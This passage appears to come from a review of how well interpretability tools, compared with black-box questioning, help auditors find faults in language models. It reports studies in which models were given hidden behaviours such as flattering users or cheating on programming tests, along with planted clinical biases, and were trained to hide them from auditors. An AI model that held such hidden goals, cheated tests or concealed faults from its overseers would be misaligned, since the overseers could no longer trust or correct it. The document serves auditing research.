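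In each test, GPT-5.1 received ten inputs with the audited model's answers, plus the output of at most one tool, and wrote a rule for predicting those answers. GPT-4.1 then applied the rule to 90 other inputs. The table gives the share of the audited model's answers that GPT-4.1 predicted correctly, with a margin of error of about 2 points.

| Information added to the ten answers | Models with no explanation | Models with true explanations | Models with false explanations |
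|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Gradients | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| SAE features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Logit lens | 74.6% | 72.8% | 75.5% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

The researchers got the explanations in the second row by starting the model's reply with its answer and the word "because", then letting the model continue. This black-box method did best when the explanations were true. When they were false or missing, only gradients and a related attribution method called relevance patching reliably helped, by about 3 to 5 points.

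The likely reason is that a network can represent a property without using it. Zhong and colleagues examined what determined the score each tool gave a field. For the logit lens, which field was being scored explained 47% of the variation, and whether the field was in the rule added only 2%. For relevance patching, the figures were 3% and 56%. An analyst using the logit lens could therefore see that the network represented a car's colour, but not whether colour affected the decision.

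The right information didn't always improve the predictions much. For rules with four fields, relevance patching raised the score for naming the correct fields from 34 to 57 out of 100, but prediction accuracy rose only from 57% to 61%. Such a rule has 15 decision points, many with their own numerical thresholds, and ten answers are too few to work out the whole rule.

A simple program that used neither a language model nor the network's internals was about as accurate as gradients. It looked for decision trees that fitted the ten answers and took a majority vote among them, which was 77.1%, 76.3% and 78.5% accurate on the three groups of models. The program had an unfair advantage, because it searched only for decision trees and the rule was one. Still, its success suggests that the gradients may have helped partly by making up for GPT-5.1's poor use of the ten answers. The benefit of internal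 measurements also shrank as more answers were collected. With only three answers, relevance patching led by about 10 points when explanations were false or missing, but this lead narrowed with more.

### Finding a hidden behaviour

An auditor usually doesn't know what kind of fault to look for. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested tools on this harder problem, using 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Each had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or cheating on programming tests. The researchers taught each behaviour through either example conversations or documents describing it. They then trained the models not to confess, using either a milder method that only demonstrated evasive replies or a stricter one that also penalised confessions.

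An investigating agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and then made ten guesses about the behaviour. An audit counted as a success if any guess was right. With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of audits.

The three best tools were all black-box, and each used a second language model to write a varied set of prompts for the agent. Success reached 58.0% when the target model continued raw text, 53.2% when it wrote the user's next message, and 51.6% when it completed replies from a chosen opening. When the agent had to write the prompts itself, the same three techniques were no better than ordinary chat.

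The value of the internal tools depended on how the researchers had trained the target. On models trained on documents and given the milder training against confession, the five internal tools raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stricter training, they lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 points. Honesty steering, which adds a direction computed from honest and dishonest replies, was the worst and cut success across all the models to 22.3%.

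Extra information can't make an ideal predictor worse, so the problem is probably how the agent used it. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the *tool-to-agent gap*. Models under honesty steering often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent pursued these false leads. It also neglected useful tools and never tried raw-text completion in two-thirds of the audits where it was available. In other audits, it had good evidence but didn't form the right hypothesis. For example, when a model cheated on programming tests, the active SAE features included one for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code.

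The apparent benefit of internal measurements depends on which tools they are compared with. For example, some models were sceptical of AI regulation when asked about specific laws. On the version with document training and the milder training against confession, the agent identified this behaviour in 1 of 16 audits using chat alone, 8 with SAE features, 14 with activation oracles, and 15 with each of two black-box tools. SAE features therefore look very helpful compared with chat alone, but not compared with those black-box tools.

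The scoring was generous because it didn't penalize the agent for up to nine wrong guesses, which someone would have to investigate in a real audit. The output limit counted only the agent's own writing, not the tools' output, so the results don't show which tool finds the most faults with the same resources.

### Clinical models with a planted bias

In *How to Train Your Model Organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) tested three tools and found that the tools helped uncover one kind of bias but not another. They trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B to answer multiple-choice medical questions with one of three biases: diagnosing women with rheumatoid arthritis, choosing aggressive treatment for young patients, or choosing low doses for Asian patients. Of 603 candidate models, they kept the 163 that showed their bias often enough when the patient belonged to the relevant group and rarely enough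 otherwise. Of these, 59 had the gender bias, 43 the age bias and 61 the race bias.

The training rewarded only the choice of answer and included no written reasoning. When the researchers later prompted the models to think step by step, the reasoning came from behavior the original model had already learned. This made the written reasoning a realistic source of black-box evidence.

The auditor, the language model Gemma 4 31B, started with ten of the audited model's answers, three of them to questions that could trigger the bias. It then had up to 15 turns to question the model or write new medical cases. A judge scored its description of the bias from 1 to 5, and the researchers averaged the scores from three audits of each model. They repeated the audits with one of three internal tools added: honesty steering, the Jacobian lens, or SAE features with labels based on clinical notes, much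 like those Ahsan and Wallace used.

The auditor did best on race and worst on age. All three tools improved its race scores, but honesty steering lowered its age scores by 0.21 on a five-point scale. The drop is small, but it shows that adding a tool can make an audit worse.

Race appeared as a stated reason in 79% of the biased answers from models with the race bias. The equivalent figures for the gender and age biases were 44% and 9%. Across the 163 models, this share had a correlation of 0.79 with the auditor's success without internal tools, although much of that may come from differences between the three biases. The tools therefore helped where the written reasoning usually revealed the bias already, but not where the auditor had the least evidence.

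A model with a race bias chose the lowest dose for a 35-year-old Asian man. Its reasoning mentioned that genetic differences might affect his metabolism, and the Jacobian lens returned "Asians", "ethnicity", "dosage", "minimal" and "smaller". With the lens, the auditor identified underdosing as the problem, and the average score for that model rose from 3.44 to 4.44. Without the lens, the auditor had described the model's answers only as clinically unsound or dangerous.

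For one model with the age bias, honesty steering lowered the score from 3.11 to 1.00, the minimum. One case mentioned the drug valproic acid, but the steered model invented a prescription for lithium. The auditor suspected a bias towards giving lithium for bipolar disorder and spent one whole audit on that idea. It never tested the effect of the patient's age in any of the three audits.

The black-box comparison was weaker than it could have been. Without internal tools, the auditor used an average of 3.4 of its 15 turns, even though the instructions encouraged it to use most or all of them. A more persistent auditor might have found more by questioning alone, which could reduce or remove the tools' advantage on race.

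### The effect of the training method

Wang, Bau and Wallace also varied how they trained the models. Supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model to copy the target answer, reduced medical accuracy more than direct preference optimisation, which teaches it to prefer one answer to another. The difference was 10% to 17% of the original model's accuracy, depending on the bias.

They could undo some of the damage by averaging the trained weights with the original ones:

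new weight = (1 − q) × original weight + q × trained weight

If training changes a weight from 1.0 to 1.5 and q is 0.8, the adjusted weight is 1.4. In one model with the age bias, reducing q to 0.8 left the bias as strong as before, while the model's other abilities moved back towards their original level. With q at 0.6 or below, the bias became too weak to count.

A model's abilities were related to what the tools found, but not in a consistent direction. Among models with the race bias, those with better medical accuracy had more bias-related words in the Jacobian lens's output (a correlation of 0.49). Among models with the gender bias, those that were better at ordinary conversation had fewer (−0.40). These correlations don't show that the differences in ability caused the differences in output, but they do show that testing a tool on models trained in only one way could give misleading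 results.

The logit lens's poor results in the hidden-rule experiment may partly reflect damage to the models that Zhong and colleagues had trained. Wang, Bau and Wallace retrained 80 of the car-buying models with preference optimisation. The original versions had scored only 86% as high as the base model in ordinary conversation, and retraining brought them closer to it. The logit lens tended to improve most on the models whose knowledge and conversational ability recovered most.

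The auditing step also added noise. Five runs of relevance patching on one of these models produced rules that were between 47% and 87% accurate. Because comparing the tools on one run per model could easily have favoured the wrong one, the researchers repeated every test five times, discarded the highest and lowest results, and averaged the rest.

### Planted and natural faults

Researchers plant faults so that they know the right answer when they score a tool. But a planted fault can be easier to find than a natural one. AuditBench cites a 2025 study by Minder and colleagues, which found that fine-tuning a model on a narrow subject leaves traces in its activations that an analyst can read even when the model is processing unrelated text.

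Wang, Bau and Wallace checked their own models for such traces. They ran each model and its original version on 10,000 ordinary web passages and averaged the difference between their activations at each of the first five tokens. They then translated these differences into words and had a language model count the words related to the planted fault. For the clinical models, the average share of related words was about 1% at most for every training method. It was 22% to 25% for some models that other researchers had trained on documents to hold a false belief about baking cakes, so an auditor could have guessed the subject of that training without asking the models about cakes.

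A natural fault may leave no such trace, because the model learns it along with everything else. The auditor also may not have an otherwise identical model without the fault for comparison.

Other features of planted faults make them harder to find. Researchers may train a model not to confess, whereas an accidental fault may not be concealed. Narrow training can also destroy the abilities that an auditor relies on. One of the original car-buying models had learned to answer in one word and wrote nothing when asked for a reason, which put the black-box method at a disadvantage.

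Removing one unrealistic feature can introduce another. Minder and colleagues recommended mixing ordinary conversations into the training data to hide the traces. When Wang, Bau and Wallace tried this on the clinical models, the models' reasoning became easier to distinguish from the original model's in all six comparisons. With one set of conversations, 11.1% of the reasoning contained bulleted lists, compared with 1.5% originally.

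Auditors have no obvious way to tell which training method best imitates a natural fault, so a tool that works on several kinds of planted fault is a safer choice than one that works on a single kind. The same caution applies to the shortcuts that researchers planted in image and sound classifiers.

### Choosing what to remove, compress or retrain

A measurement meant to guide changes to a model also needs a comparison. Seth and colleagues used CircuitKIT, the toolkit behind the circuit scores described earlier, to test whether circuits help a developer decide which parts of a model to change. They studied Llama 3.2 3B answering yes-or-no questions about short passages.

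The first experiment *pruned* the model by removing the 30% of attention heads and MLP blocks that a method ranked as least important. The table gives the pruned model's accuracy as a share of the original 75.5%. It also gives perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts ordinary text, which was 11 before pruning.

| How the method ranks components | Uses a circuit? | Accuracy kept | Perplexity |
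|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor: estimated effect on the loss | no | 102.7% | 94 |
| IBCircuit: a learned mask | yes | 98.6% | 156 |
| EAP: a single gradient | yes | 86.6% | 90 |
| EAP-IG: integrated gradients | yes | 57.1% | 36 |
| Random choice | no | 51.9% | 340,000 |
| Size of the weights | no | 50.1% | 3,335 |

A model that keeps half its accuracy answers about 38% of the questions correctly, which is worse than tossing a coin. EAP-IG, the toolkit's default method for finding circuits, was barely better than random choice on this task. But it damaged the prediction of ordinary text least, so the best method depends on what the developer wants to preserve.

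Across ten ranking methods, a circuit's patching faithfulness correlated at −0.78 with the accuracy the model kept after pruning, so a developer who chose the most faithful circuit would have tended to get a worse model. Pruning removes components permanently, while patching leaves the rest of the network running. This difference may be part of the reason, but it could explain only a weak correlation, not such a negative one. With only ten methods, the true correlation could plausibly lie between about −0.95 and −0.3, and Seth and colleagues report that its sign changes between tasks.

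The second experiment used *quantisation*, which saves memory by storing weights less precisely. The researchers used each method to select which components to protect, then reduced the others to 3 bits per weight. This time, patching faithfulness correlated only weakly (0.23) with the accuracy kept, based on averages for nine methods across two models. Ablation faithfulness had a correlation of 0.73, perhaps because the damage from rounding weights is more like setting components to zero than patching them. But the p-value for ablation was 0.031, which is above the threshold of 0.025 after correcting for just these two tests, so this result needs repeating.

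In the third experiment, the researchers fine-tuned 30% of the model's weights on 500 questions, choosing the weights either with a circuit or at random. They also fine-tuned all the weights for comparison. The best circuit gave 69.7% accuracy, compared with 66.7% for randomly chosen weights. With 300 test questions, each figure has a standard error of about 2.7 points, so a difference of 3 points could easily be chance. Across 16 combinations of method and model, random choice did better by an average of 0.1 percentage points.

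Fine-tuning only a circuit protected the model's general ability. Perplexity stayed between 12 and 14, while training all the weights raised it to between 14 and 22. Fine-tuning random selections protected the model equally well, so the benefit came from leaving 70% of the weights unchanged. Without this comparison, a developer might have credited the circuit.

Seth and colleagues ran all three experiments with a single random seed. Using different examples to find the circuits could change which parts the developer prunes, protects or trains, and the experiments don't show how much the results would vary. The experiments support checking the outcome of each change directly, but not a general rule that faithful circuits are bad for pruning.

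Simple methods can also beat SAE features at steering. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a test of controlling which language Llama 3.1 8B replies in. A direction made by subtracting average activations scored 84.5, while the same approach with SAE features scored 42.3. The two methods used different layers, so the SAE may not explain the whole difference.

### SAE probes against plain probes

A probe trained directly on the activations is the natural alternative to SAE features for detecting a known property. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared the two on 113 yes-or-no tasks, from recognising front-page headlines to identifying basketball players by name. They trained each SAE probe, a logistic probe, on the 16 or 128 features whose average activation differed most between the two classes.

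To keep lucky results from favouring SAE probes, Kantamneni and colleagues imitated someone who has to choose a method before seeing the test results:

1. Train several kinds of probe on the training data.
2. Choose the one with the highest AUROC on separate validation data.
3. Measure the chosen probe's AUROC on the test data.
4. Repeat the procedure with SAE probes added to the choices, and compare the test results.

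With plenty of balanced data, this procedure chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. Adding SAE probes gave no meaningful improvement even with very few training examples or when one class made up only 5% of the data, although using a few meaningful features might have helped when data was scarce by leaving less room to fit noise. A plain logistic probe was also more robust to mislabelled examples, and often to altered inputs such as translated text.

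Kantamneni and colleagues found that simple methods could also achieve similar results to SAE probes in tasks such as revealing spurious correlations and mislabelled data, where the probes had at first seemed to have an advantage.

Later work has mostly supported these findings. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) used artificial activations built from known features, so bad labels cannot explain its results. Plain probes had an average F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.974, while the best SAE reached about 0.88, though the probes' figure covers only the 4,096 most common features. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) introduced a design that beat older SAEs on a standard benchmark but improved on them only marginally on the 113 tasks. Training an SAE also had only a modest benefit in one check by Korznikov and colleagues, where partly random SAEs were 3–8% worse than trained ones when probes could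 use five features.

Some studies have found that SAE classifiers do better than plain ones. Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that in one such comparison, on Gemma models, the plain classifier received only the last token's activation. Kantamneni and colleagues found that the apparent advantage of SAE probes that used all the tokens shrank when plain probes could use them all too. The studies also differed in other ways, so the difference in tokens may not fully explain their results.

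All these comparisons require labelled examples. When an auditor has none and uses SAE features to suggest what to look for, as with the models that opposed AI regulation, the appropriate comparison is with a good set of black-box prompts.

### A minimum test for each use

In every test, researchers should give the measurement and the method it is compared with the same data and effort, and should not use the test cases to choose settings. They also need about 370 independent audits with the measurement and as many without it to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the audit success rate from 35% to 45% at the usual 5% significance level. Repeated audits of the same model provide less information than audits of different models, because some models are easier to audit than others.

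A method for *detecting* faults should at minimum be tested on new cases like those expected in use, including faults that arise in ways the training examples didn't cover. It should catch more faults than either a plain probe with the same labels or a classifier that uses only the text, at a number of false alarms that reviewers can handle.

Testing whether a measurement helps explain a fault requires two comparisons. Investigators should identify the cause more often with the measurement than with the best black-box tools alone, after accounting for time lost to false leads. The explanation should also correctly predict what happens when someone changes the input or the component said to be responsible, and a matched random change should have a smaller effect.

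Researchers should record which models or inputs are likely to fail before testing them, then compare the forecast's accuracy with that of a forecast based on the model's confidence or past error rates. If they use a circuit's faithfulness to predict how well a model will survive pruning, they should test the prediction on tasks and models they did not use to choose the faithfulness score.

To justify a repair, a developer should apply it and measure both the original fault and the model's other abilities on new inputs. The repair should work better than both a random change of the same size and the simplest ordinary fix, such as a new instruction or a little more training. The developer should also repeat the search for the feature or circuit, and the repair, with several random seeds.
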